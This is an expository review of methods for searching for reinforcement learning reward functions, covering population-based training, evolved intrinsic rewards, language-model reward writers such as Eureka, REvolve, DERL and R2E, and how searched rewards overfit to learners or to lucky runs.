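The task of standing up also shows how hard it is to choose a measure of fitness. Few agents reached the full standing height of about 1.4 metres. Many others learned to sit up or rise to one knee, and a pass-or-fail measure would have given all of them zero, so Faust and colleagues used height instead. Neither height nor the standard reward quite captured the intended behaviour. The best agent by height rose to just above kneeling and stayed there, while an agent selected for the standard reward stood up, fell over and started again.

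### Selecting agents while they learn

These searches train every agent from scratch to completion before selecting among them. Population-based training, introduced in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard et al., 2017), selects agents while they are still learning, so the search takes one training run for each member of the population. *A Generalized Framework for Population Based Training* (Li, Dalibard et al., 2019) presents a version that makes no assumptions about the network or the training procedure.

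*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) used the method to evolve rewards for capture the flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams of two try to carry each other's flag to their own base, and the team with more captures after five minutes wins. Tagging an opponent sends that player back to their own base. An agent takes 4,500 actions per game, and agents rewarded only for the final result learned nothing.

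Each agent received a reward for each of 13 events, such as picking up a flag, tagging an opponent or losing a flag to the other team. Each agent had its own weight for each event.

1. Start 30 agents, each with its own network, reward weights and learning settings.
2. Let them play thousands of games in parallel, with teammates and opponents of similar strength. Each network learns from its own rewards.
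3. Use the results of the games to update each agent's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength that comes from chess.
4. From time to time, compare an agent with another one drawn at random. Estimate from their ratings how likely two copies of one agent are to beat two copies of the other.
5. If the estimate passes a set threshold, replace the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one, including its network, reward weights and settings.
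6. Raise or lower each copied reward weight by 20 per cent with a probability of 5 per cent, and do the same for most of the settings. Let the agent play 1,000 games before changing it again.

Inheritance is Lamarckian. The mutation rate is so low that about half of the copies keep the original's exact reward weights. Training lasted about 450,000 games, so even rare changes could accumulate.

Mutation multiplies a weight by 0.8 or 1.2, so it can never change the weight's sign. Jaderberg and colleagues chose the signs in advance, positive for events like capturing a flag and negative for events like an opponent capturing one. Evolution could therefore change how much each event mattered, but not whether it was rewarded or penalized. Kanagawa and Doya built in much less, since even the sign of their agents' food reward had to evolve.

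The weights changed during training. Early on, agents had a large reward for picking up the opponents' flag. Later this reward shrank, while the reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for an opponent capturing the flag roughly doubled. A reward that changes as the agents improve may be better for them than any fixed reward, but it means the search leaves no single reward to give to a new learner.

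### How much the evolved rewards added

Jaderberg and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time. In one of their tests, called fetch, two copies of an agent collect flags without opponents on maps they have never seen. The agents had trained only on the full game.

| Training | Reward | Flags per match |
|---|---|---|
| One agent playing with and against itself | Quake's default points | 9 |
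| Population | Quake's default points | 14 |
| Population | Evolved | 23 |
| Population, with a network that works at two speeds | Evolved | 37 |

The second and third rows differ only in the reward, so the increase of about 64 per cent in the score comes from replacing the default points with evolved rewards. This test measures how well agents find their way and cooperate, not whether they win against opponents. In the full game, teams of two complete agents captured 16 more flags per game on average than teams of two humans. That result depends on the whole method, and the agents reacted faster and tagged more accurately than humans.

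The comparison isolates the effect of changing the reward, but not the effect of evolving it. Quake's default points reward only six of the 13 events, while the evolved rewards gave every event some weight from the start. Part of the improvement may come from weighting more events, including penalties for what opponents achieve. Training a population with its random starting weights held fixed would show how much evolution contributed.

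Population-based training can also discard good rewards too early. Bai and colleagues warn that it may lose "late bloomers", agents that improve slowly at first but would end up ahead. In Sorg's fishing world, for example, a system that compares agents early would replace those still learning to fish with ones that eat worms. Bai and colleagues describe a later version, FIRE PBT, that considers how fast agents are improving and divides the population into groups to keep more variety. This should help slow starters that are already improving, but not those whose progress comes all at once.

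### Who plays with whom

In some games, an agent that helps its group does worse than the other members. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) studied two such five-player games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone leaves the field to clean polluted water, which earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly if players pick too many in one place, and not at all once an area is bare.

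Each agent receives a reward for its own apples plus an internal reward that depends on how all five players have been doing:

$$r_i = r_i^E + \mathbf{v}^{T}\sigma(\mathbf{W}^{T}\mathbf{f}_i+\mathbf{b})$$

Here $r_i^E$ is the agent's reward from the game. The list $\mathbf{f}_i$ contains the five players' recent rewards, with the agent's own first. Each reward's weight falls by 2.5 per cent per step, so it halves after about 27 steps. The function $\sigma$ turns negative numbers into 0. Evolution adjusts the 14 numbers in $\mathbf{W}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{v}$, which define a small reward network. The evolved network can reward an agent for other players' success, penalise it for their success or ignore their success.

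Whether a reward for helping others can spread depends on how the experimenter forms groups and counts fitness. In a constructed example, one of five players cleans, which makes ten more apples grow, and all five share these equally. The cleaner gets two of them but misses five apples it could have picked, so it ends up three apples worse off, while the group as a whole gains five.

If groups form at random, agents whose reward makes them clean get fewer apples on average than selfish agents, and selection removes that reward. If cleaners play only with other cleaners, each gets $10-5=5$ apples more than an agent in a group where nobody cleans, so the reward spreads. The experimenter can also give all five players the same reward network and use the group's total as that network's fitness. A reward for cleaning then scores 25 and a selfish one scores 0, even if the players meet at random.

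Wang and colleagues tried all three arrangements. They grouped similar agents by ranking them on how cooperative they had recently been. For the shared version, they kept the reward networks in a separate population, and each game used one reward network and five policy networks. The policies learned quickly from their rewards during games, while both populations evolved more slowly, with policies selected for their own score and reward networks for the group's total.

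| Groups | Reward network | Outcome in Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Random | None | Total score falls to 0 |
| Random | One per agent | No better |
| Similar agents together | None | No better |
| Similar agents together | One per agent | High score |
| Random | One shared by the group | Equally high score |

Grouping alone didn't help, presumably because each agent still learned only from its own apples. Reward networks alone didn't help either, because selection favored selfish behavior. In Harvest, agents without a reward network picked apples as fast as they could and collected about 400 per game. Agents with individual reward networks and random groups did moderately better, and those with shared reward networks did much better.

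The evolved networks differed between the games. In Cleanup, one of the two weights in $\mathbf{v}$ went to nearly 0, and Wang and colleagues think it was enough for agents to find other players' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both weights were large, with opposite signs, and the researchers suggest that agents there also needed a way to keep others from picking too much. This reading is reasonable, but they didn't test it by changing a weight and watching how the agents behaved.

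Selection predictably favours cooperation, because the shared reward network's fitness is the total the group earns. More interestingly, a reward defined by 14 numbers is enough to make agents cooperate while each learns separately. This evolved reward did about as well as a hand-written one based on dislike of inequality, so evolution replaced the designer's work without clearly improving on it. Unlike in a natural group, a selfish agent can't keep its own reward while the others use a cooperative one, and every agent knows exactly what the others have earned.

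### Formulas and on-off signals

In all of these searches except Wang and colleagues', the reward was a short list of weights. Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, instead evolved whole formulas by mutation and crossover, much as Niekum did in a gridworld. A formula could use arithmetic, trigonometry and comparisons in up to three layers of operations.

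Only some of their agents learned from these formulas. In the tasks with simulated bodies, half of the 50 agents did, and the other half evolved their networks directly without any reward. All of them added their experience to a shared store from which the learners trained. The system received the environment's reward only as a total at the end of each episode and used it as fitness.

The combined method beat direct evolution of networks in three of four tasks with simulated bodies. Agents that learned only from evolved formulas failed to find good policies in those tasks, although they reached the maximum score in two simple video games, PixelCopter and Catcher. The formulas seem useful as part of a larger system, but this comparison doesn't show that selecting them mattered, because learners with random formulas might also have added useful variety to the population.

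Sheikh and colleagues print one formula from PixelCopter, a game where the player steers a helicopter past obstacles. It has 22 operations, while the curiosity-based method they use for comparison has 5,634 parameters. They say the formula is easier to analyse than a neural network, but don't claim that it is interpretable. If the operations do what their names suggest and the action is coded as 0 or 1, the formula gives a reward of 0 in every situation. Either the printed version differs from what the learner used, or the agent learned nothing from it. A reader can discover this by working through the 22 operations, which would be far harder with a network.

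Muszyński, Hofmann and Wang (2021), in *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution*, proposed letting evolution choose the reward separately at every time step, without any terms defined in advance, but their experiment in the video game Pong covered only eight possible reward signals. Each signal assigned a reward of 0 or 1 to each of three ball positions, which were behind the opponent's paddle, between the paddles and behind the agent's own paddle. After each million steps of training, the algorithm removed the worst signal for each of three goals and added new ones until it had tried all eight.

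| Goal | Ball behind opponent | Ball in play | Ball behind agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning points | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Losing points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keeping the ball in play | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The search found the obvious reward for winning. For losing, it chose no reward, which works because an untrained agent already loses almost every point. Several other signals did about as well, and the algorithm broke ties at random, so this choice means little. The reward it chose for keeping the ball in play is less obvious, since the agent also receives it when the opponent misses. With eight candidates, however, evolution had no advantage over trying them all, and the experiment doesn't test whether the method would work with a free choice at every step.

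### Numerical searches since 2025

Recent work still selects rewards while agents learn. Faust and colleagues trained and scored their agents on the same task, so their search could favour rewards that worked only there. Usaratniwart and colleagues' 2026 search addresses this weakness by using separate validation environments. In Bailey's 2025 simulation, every population with fixed rewards collapsed, which supports Jaderberg and colleagues' use of rewards that change during training.

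A person still has to decide which quantities these rewards can use. Some newer methods evolve the reward function itself. *REvolve* (2024) uses GPT-4 to mutate and cross over reward functions, and *R^2E* (2026) is another evolutionary method for designing them.

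## Reward programs written and revised by language models

A language model can write the whole reward function as a program, including which quantities it uses, rather than only tuning weights. Niekum's evolutionary search also varied the structure of its Push programs, but random mutation ignores what a variable stands for. A language model trained on large amounts of code and text is much more likely to propose a sensible change, such as rewarding a robot hand for moving its fingertips towards an object.

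*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) turned this into an outer loop that automates trial-and-error reward design, with OpenAI's GPT-4 generating new candidates. The paper cites a survey in which 92 per cent of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89 per cent considered the results suboptimal.

### One round of Eureka

1. GPT-4 receives a short description of the task and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the robot can observe. An automatic script leaves out the benchmark's own reward code.
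2. It writes 16 reward functions independently of each other. Each must return the total reward and the value of every component. Some of the programs crash, but in every environment at least one of the first 16 ran.
3. Each working reward function trains a new policy once.
4. Eureka scores the policies with the task's fitness measure and keeps only the best reward function of the round.
5. It lists how the fitness and each component of that reward changed during training. Ma and colleagues call this list the reward reflection.
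6. GPT-4 receives the winning code, the list and some general advice, and writes 16 revised versions.

In a hypothetical example of one revision, a robot arm has to open a drawer by 40 centimetres, and the first program rewards it for reaching the handle and for pulling.

```python
def reward(distance, opening):   # both in metres
    reach = 1 / (1 + distance)
    pull = opening
    return reach + pull, {"reach": reach, "pull": pull}
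```

During training, `reach` climbs from 0.67 to 0.98, but `pull` stays near 0.02 and the arm opens the drawer in only 8 per cent of attempts. Opening the drawer by a centimetre adds 0.01 to the reward, while letting the hand slip 5 centimetres off the handle subtracts 0.048, so an arm that sometimes slips when it pulls gets more reward by holding still. Eureka recommends rescaling, rewriting or dropping a component that barely changes, and the revised program rescales both components.

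```python
def reward(distance, opening):
    reach = 0.2 / (1 + distance)
    pull = 10 * opening
    return reach + pull, {"reach": reach, "pull": pull}
```

Each centimetre of opening now adds 0.1 to the reward, and the slip subtracts 0.01. The fitness score alone would have shown GPT-4 that the arm failed, but not that it reached the handle and stopped there.

A language model's description of its revision can be wrong. In one published example, a simulated hand has to turn an object to a series of target orientations. GPT-4's first reward scored 9.29. For the second, it added what it described as a penalty for large rotation speeds, and the score rose to 10.43. But the formula subtracts $e^{-10(v-5)}$ when the speed $v$ is above 5. This term is almost 1 just above the limit and only 0.00005 at a speed of 6, so fast rotation is barely penalized. Each candidate also had only one training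 run, so the higher score may be due to chance.

### Results on 29 tasks

Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, each with five rounds, so they tried up to 400 reward functions per task. The 29 tasks use ten kinds of simulated robot. Nine of the tasks come from the Isaac Gym simulator and include running, hovering and opening a cabinet. The other 20 come from the Dexterity benchmark, in which a pair of robot hands throws objects, pours from a kettle or takes the cap off a pen.

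Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's results with those of the reward functions that the benchmarks' designers had written. According to the abstract, Eureka outperformed these experts on 83 per cent of the tasks. In the detailed results, it matched or beat them on all nine Isaac tasks and 15 of the 20 Dexterity tasks. That is 24 of 29, or 83 per cent, so the abstract's figure seems to count ties as wins. The average improvement was 52 per cent, on a scale where the task reward scores 0 and the human reward scores 1. Because a few tasks had extreme scores, Ma and colleagues limited each score to between 0 and 3 before averaging.

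They also tested which parts of the method mattered.

| Change to Eureka | Result |
|---|---|
| 32 first attempts, no revision | Worse than two rounds of 16 |
| Feedback contains only the fitness score | Average score on the Isaac tasks falls by 28.6% |
| GPT-3.5 instead of GPT-4 | Lower scores, but still at or above the human reward on most Isaac tasks |
| Search starts from the human reward | Better than Eureka alone and the human reward on every task tried |

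Ma and colleagues suggest, based on the last result, that human designers usually know which quantities matter but are worse at combining them. Faust and colleagues' reweighted rewards are consistent with this.

Eureka also produced a reward for spinning a pen between the fingers of a simulated hand, a task that had no human-written reward. The hand first learned to turn the pen to random orientations and then, with the same reward, to follow the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin. The reward alone was not enough, since the hand never completed a spin without the first stage.

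### What the correlation with human rewards means

Ma and colleagues tested whether Eureka had merely rewritten the human rewards for the nine Isaac tasks. For every step of a policy's training under a Eureka reward, they calculated both the Eureka and human rewards, then correlated the two sets of values. Most correlations were weak, and they were weaker on harder tasks. A few were negative, even though the Eureka reward performed much better than the human one. Ma and colleagues conclude that Eureka can discover design principles that go against human intuition.

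Weak correlations are good evidence that the programs aren't reworded copies of the human rewards, but they don't show that the two rewards lead to different behaviour. Suppose that B's potential is 12 instead of 5 in the earlier path from A through B to the goal C. On the direct route, the task reward is 0 and then 10, while the shaped reward is $0.9\times12-2=8.8$ and then $10-12=-2$. The correlation over these two steps is −1, yet the best policy is the same under both rewards.

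A negative correlation can also come from a mistake. One of the printed examples, again for the hand that turns an object, has a correlation of −0.26 and scores 1.45 times the human reward. Its program compares two orientations using a number that is 1 or −1 if they match and 0 if the object is half a turn away. According to a comment in the code, the next line keeps a distance between 0 and 1, but this is false for negative values, so the rotation term is 1 for one kind of match, 1.65 for the other and 1 for half a turn. Its minimum is 0.78, at a third of a turn. The hand can still learn from this term because the reward rises towards a match in both directions from the minimum. This looks more like a harmless error than a new principle, and it may account for part of the negative correlation.

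### Transfer to real robots

A reward that scores well in simulation may damage a real robot. A simulated robot can often move faster by straining its motors, so a search for high scores favours rewards that don't penalise the strain. In *DrEureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) changed the language model's instructions to ask for safety terms, such as smooth and stable movement, from the start. They argue that adding these terms afterwards could make the robot too cautious, because nobody would have balanced them against the rest of the reward.

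The second problem is that a simulator never matches the real world exactly. Engineers usually train the policy under many values of friction, mass and other physical settings, but if the range is too wide, the robot learns nothing. DrEureka changes one setting at a time and records the range in which the first policy still works. The language model then chooses which settings to vary and by how much within those ranges. After a final round of training in simulation, the policy runs on the real robot without further learning.

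On a small four-legged robot, the resulting policies walked 34 per cent faster and 20 per cent farther than policies trained with a human-designed reward and human-chosen physical settings. A robot hand turned a cube almost 300 per cent more times in the same period than it did with the human-designed setup. The four-legged robot also learned to balance and walk on a yoga ball for minutes, a task for which no earlier setup existed.

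These results show that reward programs do not work only by exploiting the simulator. They are weaker evidence about the effect of the reward itself, because the comparison changes the reward and the physical settings together. The cube result also comes from the best of several policies tried on the real hand. As in Elfwing and colleagues' robot tests, the search ended before testing on the robot began.

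### Human preference as fitness

Eureka needs a fitness formula, and a simple one can fail to capture what people want. For a simulated humanoid, fitness was forward speed. Ma and colleagues tried replacing the automatic feedback with a person's comments, using one reward function per round. The first policy moved by squat jumps. After a complaint, the robot waddled with its body low, and after another it hopped on one foot. GPT-4 then dropped the penalty for a low body, and the person had to ask for it again. The final robot ran a little slower than the one from the automatic search, but most of the 20 students who watched both preferred it.

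*REvolve* uses human judgement to measure fitness. People watch pairs of videos lasting 30 to 40 seconds, choose the better behaviour in each pair, and tick boxes to mark what was good or needs work. The choices determine each reward function's Elo rating, and the ticked points go into the prompt for revising it. The tasks were driving a simulated car, making a humanoid run, and opening a door with a robot hand.

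*REvolve* also keeps a population of reward functions, divided into several groups. For a mutation, GPT-4 changes one component of a reward function. For a crossover, it combines the best components of two. A new reward function joins its group if its fitness is at least the group's average, and some reward functions occasionally move between groups. The researchers call Eureka a greedy search because it keeps only one candidate per round, and they report that REvolve outperforms Eureka with the same number of candidates.

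Another objection is that anyone who can write a good fitness function could write a good reward just as easily. This is a fair point for driving, but it doesn't hold for most of Eureka's tasks. A success criterion such as "the drawer is open" is easy to write but hard to learn from. Human ratings are therefore worth collecting mainly for tasks where nobody can state what counts as success.

### A proposer that learns from its trials

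Eureka and REvolve don't train GPT-4 as they test rewards, and each new search starts without the results of earlier ones. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (DERL) trains the model that proposes the rewards, a small language model with half a billion parameters. This model combines four given scores, $g_1$ to $g_4$, using numbers and arithmetic instead of writing free code. In the text-based tasks, $g_1$ is 1 if the agent completes the task, and the other three scores rate its steps in the first, middle and last third of the attempt.

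In each outer step, the proposer writes eight reward formulas, and each is used to train a separate policy, which is also a language model. The policies are then tested on a held-out fifth of the training data. An update to the proposer's weights makes a formula more likely if its policy scored above the average of the eight, and less likely if it scored below. The results of the trials accumulate in these weights, and there is no population of rewards to maintain.

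The table shows success rates (%) in ALFWorld, a simulated household, and ScienceWorld, which has school science tasks. RLVMR, which uses a hand-designed reward for reasoning steps, previously had the best published results on ALFWorld.

| Reward | ALFWorld | ALFWorld, new task types | ScienceWorld | ScienceWorld, new task types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward | 76.6 | 29.7 | 21.1 | 10.9 |
| Average of the four scores | 88.1 | 30.5 | 37.9 | 18.0 |
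| RLVMR | 89.1 | 56.3 | 46.9 | 26.5 |
| DERL, one reward | 91.0 | 65.0 | 47.7 | 30.1 |
| DERL, a new reward each round | 91.8 | 76.4 | 98.2 | 31.3 |

On familiar tasks, the results for the single DERL reward and RLVMR are too close to say which is better, but DERL leads more clearly on new task types. Changing the reward during training doubled success on familiar science tasks but barely helped on new ones. In mathematics, where the task reward already works well, the gains were mostly small. In training on the MATH benchmark, for example, the single reward raised accuracy on it from 59.1 to 60.5 per cent.

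The researchers also tested whether training the proposer helped, by giving three proposers the same number of inner runs on GSM8K. The final policy answered 79.2 per cent of the questions correctly with the trained proposer, 77.2 per cent with GPT-4o revising its formulas in the style of Eureka, and 76.5 per cent with random samples from the untrained proposer. With the task reward alone, it answered 75.8 per cent correctly. The average quality of GPT-4o's proposals didn't improve over seven rounds, although the model received the scores of its previous ones.

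This comparison is well controlled, but one printed ALFWorld run suggests that the proposer learns mainly to avoid bad formulas. The average validation score rose from 0.44 to 0.87 in four steps because the proposer stopped writing formulas that crashed or punished success. The best score barely changed, from 0.895 to 0.898. In the fourth step, the proposer wrote $g_1+0.5(g_2+0.5(g_3+0.5(g_4+0.5)))$ three times, scoring 0.875, 0.893 and 0.879. It had already written the same formula in the first step, scoring 0.885. In that run, choosing the best of the first eight formulas would have done about as well.

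On ALFWorld, searching for one reward takes about $1.2\times10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. If one of the first few formulas is already good, most of that computation adds little.

### Several roles and a shared pool

Eureka's rewards can also get worse between rounds. Each round revises only the best reward function from the previous round, so if all 16 revisions are worse, the next round still starts from one of them. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five best reward functions found so far in a shared pool and gives one language model three different sets of instructions. The "Explorer" proposes unfamiliar reward terms, the "Guardian" makes small changes that should stabilize training, and the "Evolver" combines two rewards from the pool. After a first round without roles, the Explorer writes 12 of the 16 candidates and the other two roles write two each. By the fifth round,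 the Explorer writes none and the others write eight each.

The R2E experiments used 14 tasks from Isaac Gym and the Dexterity benchmark, with Alibaba's Qwen3-Max as the language model for every method. Each search tried 80 reward functions, and the best one was then used to train five new policies. The comparison included a version of REvolve without human judges and RF-Agent, another system from 2026, which treats reward design as a tree search. R2E had the best average result on every task.

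Chang and colleagues report average scores on the six Isaac tasks, using the same scale as Ma and colleagues, on which the human reward scores 1. The second column of the table shows the averages without the cabinet-opening task.

| Method | All six tasks | Without the cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 1.46 | 1.13 |
| REvolve, automated | 1.97 | 1.19 |
| RF-Agent | 2.15 | 1.26 |
| R2E | 2.49 | 1.36 |

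(Chang and colleagues report 1.85 for REvolve, but its six results give 1.97.) The order stays the same, but most of the gain over the human reward comes from the cabinet task. Agents trained with the human reward open the cabinet in only 12 per cent of attempts, so a method that always succeeds scores more than 8. Ma and colleagues' upper limit of 3 per task would have prevented such a high score.

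The automated version of REvolve beat Eureka on five of the six tasks, which supports the claim that keeping a population of reward functions is better than keeping only the best one, with or without human judges. It did much worse than Eureka on the sixth task, in which a four-legged robot learns to run.

### Had the model already seen the answer?

If GPT-4's training data included the benchmarks' reward code, Eureka might have been reproducing reward code from that data instead of designing its own. Ma and colleagues reply that both benchmarks came out around or after September 2021, when GPT-4's training data ended. They also left the reward code out of the prompt. The weak correlations between Eureka's rewards and the human-written ones are also evidence against copying.

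This is a reasonable defence for the Dexterity tasks, which date from 2022. It is weaker for running and balancing, which researchers had studied for years in other simulators, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. They also tested Eureka on an older version of the running humanoid, from a widely used collection that OpenAI released in 2016. The humanoid reached a speed of 7.68 when trained with Eureka's reward, compared with 5.92 with the official one. Copying the official reward can't explain the difference, but GPT-4 may have improved on a reward it remembered.

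The prompt can also contain part of the answer. For the humanoid in Isaac Gym, it includes a variable called `potentials`, which tracks the distance to a target. The change in this variable between steps measures progress, which is also how fitness is measured in that task. In the experiment with human comments, GPT-4's first program for the same robot has inputs called `up_weight`, `heading_weight` and `joints_at_limit_cost_scale`. These names don't occur in the observation code that Ma and colleagues print for the humanoid, and they look like the settings of an existing reward function. They may have been in the prompt for that experiment, or GPT-4 may have reproduced them from its training data. The experiment was separate from the 29-task comparison, so it can't show that the main results depend on memorization.

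The original defence, that the language model could not have seen the benchmark in training, no longer held by 2026. Isaac Gym had been public for about five years, and Ma and colleagues had promised to publish Eureka's rewards, so Qwen3-Max could have learned from both. Chang and colleagues' ranking of search methods is still fair because all of them use the same model, but the methods' scores relative to the human reward are harder to interpret.

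Testing on new tasks is the best protection against memorization. The yoga ball and pen spinning tasks come closest to being new, but neither has a human-written reward for comparison. Memorization is less of a concern for DERL, because its reward is a formula over four scores, which leaves little to memorize.

### How strong were the human rewards?

Ma and colleagues describe the human rewards as the work of experts because active researchers wrote them for tasks they had designed, but some of these rewards were poor. In one Dexterity task, two hands have to bring a kettle's spout to a bucket, and agents trained with the human reward succeeded in 11 per cent of attempts. Once the fingers of both hands are close to the handles, this reward adds $0.5-2d$, where $d$ is the distance between the spout and the bucket's handle. If $d$ is more than 0.25, this bonus becomes a penalty, so it is better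 for the agent to keep one hand away. GPT-4 changed the term to $1-2d$, multiplied it by five and reduced the penalties for distant fingers. Success rose to 91 per cent after this single round of revision.

This improvement is useful, but it is more like fixing a bug than surpassing an expert. A careful designer might have found the same flaw after watching a few training runs.

The number of training runs makes the comparison less even. Eureka's main results use the best of five searches, so each selected reward comes from up to 400 candidates. The human reward is a single candidate, and nobody knows how many versions its designers discarded. Ma and colleagues gave the human rewards one advantage by using learning settings tuned for them. They also trained five new policies with each final reward, which reduces the effect of luck on the results.

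Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight graphics processors, so the five searches for a task took less than five days in total.

A fairer baseline would be the human-written reward after a search over its weights with the same budget of 400 runs. Faust and colleagues got their large gain with the running humanoid from reweighting alone. Neither Ma and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues include this comparison. Their results show that a language model with hundreds of trials beats an untuned human-written reward, but not how much of the gain requires a language model.

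### Selection or prior knowledge

Ma and colleagues' test with 32 first attempts suggests that evolutionary search improves on the rewards a language model writes at first. Chang and colleagues varied the number of rounds and the number of candidates per round in separate experiments, and combining the results allows a finer comparison. The tasks include making a four-legged ant run, turning an object with a hand, and taking the cap off a pen.

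| Candidates | Ant | Hand | Pen cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 in one round | 4.83 | 16.6 | 39% |
| 20 in five rounds | 6.08 | 19.1 | 60% |
| 48 in three rounds | 5.76 | 20.6 | 65% |
| 40 in five rounds | 6.57 | 20.9 | 75% |
| 80 in five rounds | 7.26 | 23.4 | 90% |

Forty candidates generated over five rounds did better on all three tasks than 48 generated over three, so revision provides a benefit that more samples don't. But the language model's prior knowledge accounts for a large share of the performance. On the hand task, the best of the first 16 rewards already beat the human reward, which scored 11.4. On a task that required lifting a pot with two hands, every first attempt failed, so the result depended entirely on revision.

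Chang and colleagues also weakened selection by enlarging the pool from five rewards to 16, while keeping the model and the number of candidates the same. New rewards were then more often based on poor ones. Success with the pen cap fell from 90 to 56 per cent, and the ant's score fell from 7.26 to 3.84. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that selection matters.

The ant's result also shows how noisy such searches are. The pool keeps the best reward from the first round, so a five-round search shouldn't end up worse than a one-round search. Yet the five-round search scored 3.84, below the 4.83 that another search reached after its first round. Either the five-round search started with worse candidates, or the reward it chose was selected because of a lucky training run. Small differences between the search methods could have the same cause, and repeating each search several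 times would show how many of them are real.

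## How searched rewards fail with new learners, new worlds and flawed fitness measures

A search tests each reward with a particular learner, on a few random seeds, against one fitness measure, and only in the situations its agents reach. Anyone who reuses the winning reward usually changes at least one of these conditions, and the reward can then do much worse than it did in the search.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

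Booth, Knox and colleagues, in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), tested how much the best reward depends on the learner. They used Singh and colleagues' hungry-thirsty world, with the same fitness measure and kind of four-number rewards, but in 200-step episodes. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each of 5,196 rewards for 2,000 episodes and ranked the rewards by average fitness. Then they changed one learning setting and ranked the rewards again.

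Deep networks take minutes to train, so Booth and colleagues trained them with only 107 rewards, all written by people in a separate study. The table compares the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

| What changed | Rewards | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
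| Discount factor, 0.99 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
| Discount factor, 0.8 to 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 to 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO to A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, PPO to Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| The other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

A tau of 0.07 means that, of two rewards, the one that does better with a discount factor of 0.99 also does better with 0.8 only about 54 per cent of the time. A meal ten steps away keeps 90 per cent of its value at 0.99, 11 per cent at 0.8 and 0.1 per cent at 0.5. A short-sighted learner therefore needs rewards along the way that a far-sighted one can do without.

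Some of the disagreement must be noise, because even two sets of ten runs with identical settings would rank thousands of similar rewards differently. The extreme cases are more convincing, since Booth and colleagues ran them another 1,000 times. One reward gives 0.1 when the agent is neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it spent about 94,000 steps free of hunger with a discount factor of 0.8, but only about 13,000 with 0.99. A likely reason is that never eating has a value of $-1/(1-0.99)=-100$ with the higher discount factor and only −5 with the lower one. If the value estimates start near zero, they have much further to fall at 0.99 before the learner can tell good actions from bad ones.

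The best rewards also differ from the one Singh and colleagues found. With discount factors of 0.99 and 0.5, the best reward gives a hungry agent nothing extra for quenching its thirst. For PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards is the task reward. Booth and colleagues' Q-learning agents trained for 400,000 steps, while Singh and colleagues' agents lived for 75,000, so the longer training may have made the thirst penalty unnecessary.

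A person who revises a reward by hand is also running a small outer loop. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports trial-and-error reward tuning in all eight publications whose authors described their process. To observe this, Booth and colleagues gave 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, 17 of them doctoral students, an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for the hungry-thirsty world. The participants tried 4.1 different rewards on average.

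Booth and colleagues then retrained agents on all these rewards with standard versions of three algorithms. They counted a participant as having overfitted if a discarded reward did clearly better than the participant's final choice with at least one algorithm. By this measure, 15 of 22 participants (68 per cent) overfitted. The measure is strict, since even someone who picked the best reward on average could fail it because of one algorithm. But some differences were very large. One participant discarded a reward that gave 138,092 steps without hunger with the algorithm DDQN and submitted one that gave 1,031.

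Of the participants, 53 per cent submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong when food and water were in opposite corners. One such reward gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. If food and water are nine steps apart, an agent that eats until it gets thirsty, fetches a drink and returns earns about 0.09 per step, even if it never gets thirsty on the way back. An agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking earns about 0.17 per step, so under this reward the agent does best by never eating.

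Most participants (83 per cent) chose their reward values by judging how good each condition was, and only 30 per cent mentioned that rewards add up over time. All the available algorithms could have learned from the task reward, but 97 per cent of participants added something to it.

Booth and colleagues recommend writing two rewards, one that defines the task and one that helps a particular learner. They suggest treating the second as one of the learner's settings and tuning it together with the others. Elfwing and colleagues did this when they evolved shaping rewards and learning settings together, whereas Chiang and colleagues fixed the reward before searching over network sizes. If a reward has to work for many learners, the outer loop can average its fitness over several of them, but testing five learners takes five times as many training runs as testing one.

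Rewards can avoid overfitting to the learner. Zheng and colleagues used gradients to learn rewards over many lifetimes and reported that these rewards also worked for other kinds of agents (cited in Metoyer, 2026, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*).

### Winners that were lucky

Booth and colleagues' retests also show that selecting a result for its large difference can exaggerate that difference. In their first ten runs, one reward gave 232,055 steps without hunger with DDQN and 107 with A2C. They picked this reward because it had the largest difference. In 30 further runs, the averages were about 139,000 and 15,000, so the difference shrank by nearly half.

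The same thing happens to the winner of any noisy search. Suppose an outer loop tests 100 rewards that are all equally good, with a true fitness of 60, and that luck in training adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 10. The probability that all 100 scores are less than $x$ standard deviations above the true value is $\Phi(x)^{100}$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability for a single score. With $\varphi$ as the normal density, the average highest score is therefore

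$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\cdot 100\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{99}\,dx \approx 2.51$$

standard deviations above the truth. The winner scores about 85, although it is no better than the others. If the experimenter trains new agents on it with fresh seeds, their average score will be about 60. The exaggeration grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.5 standard deviations for 10 to 3.2 for 1,000. Averaging ten runs per candidate reduces it to about a third, at ten times the cost.

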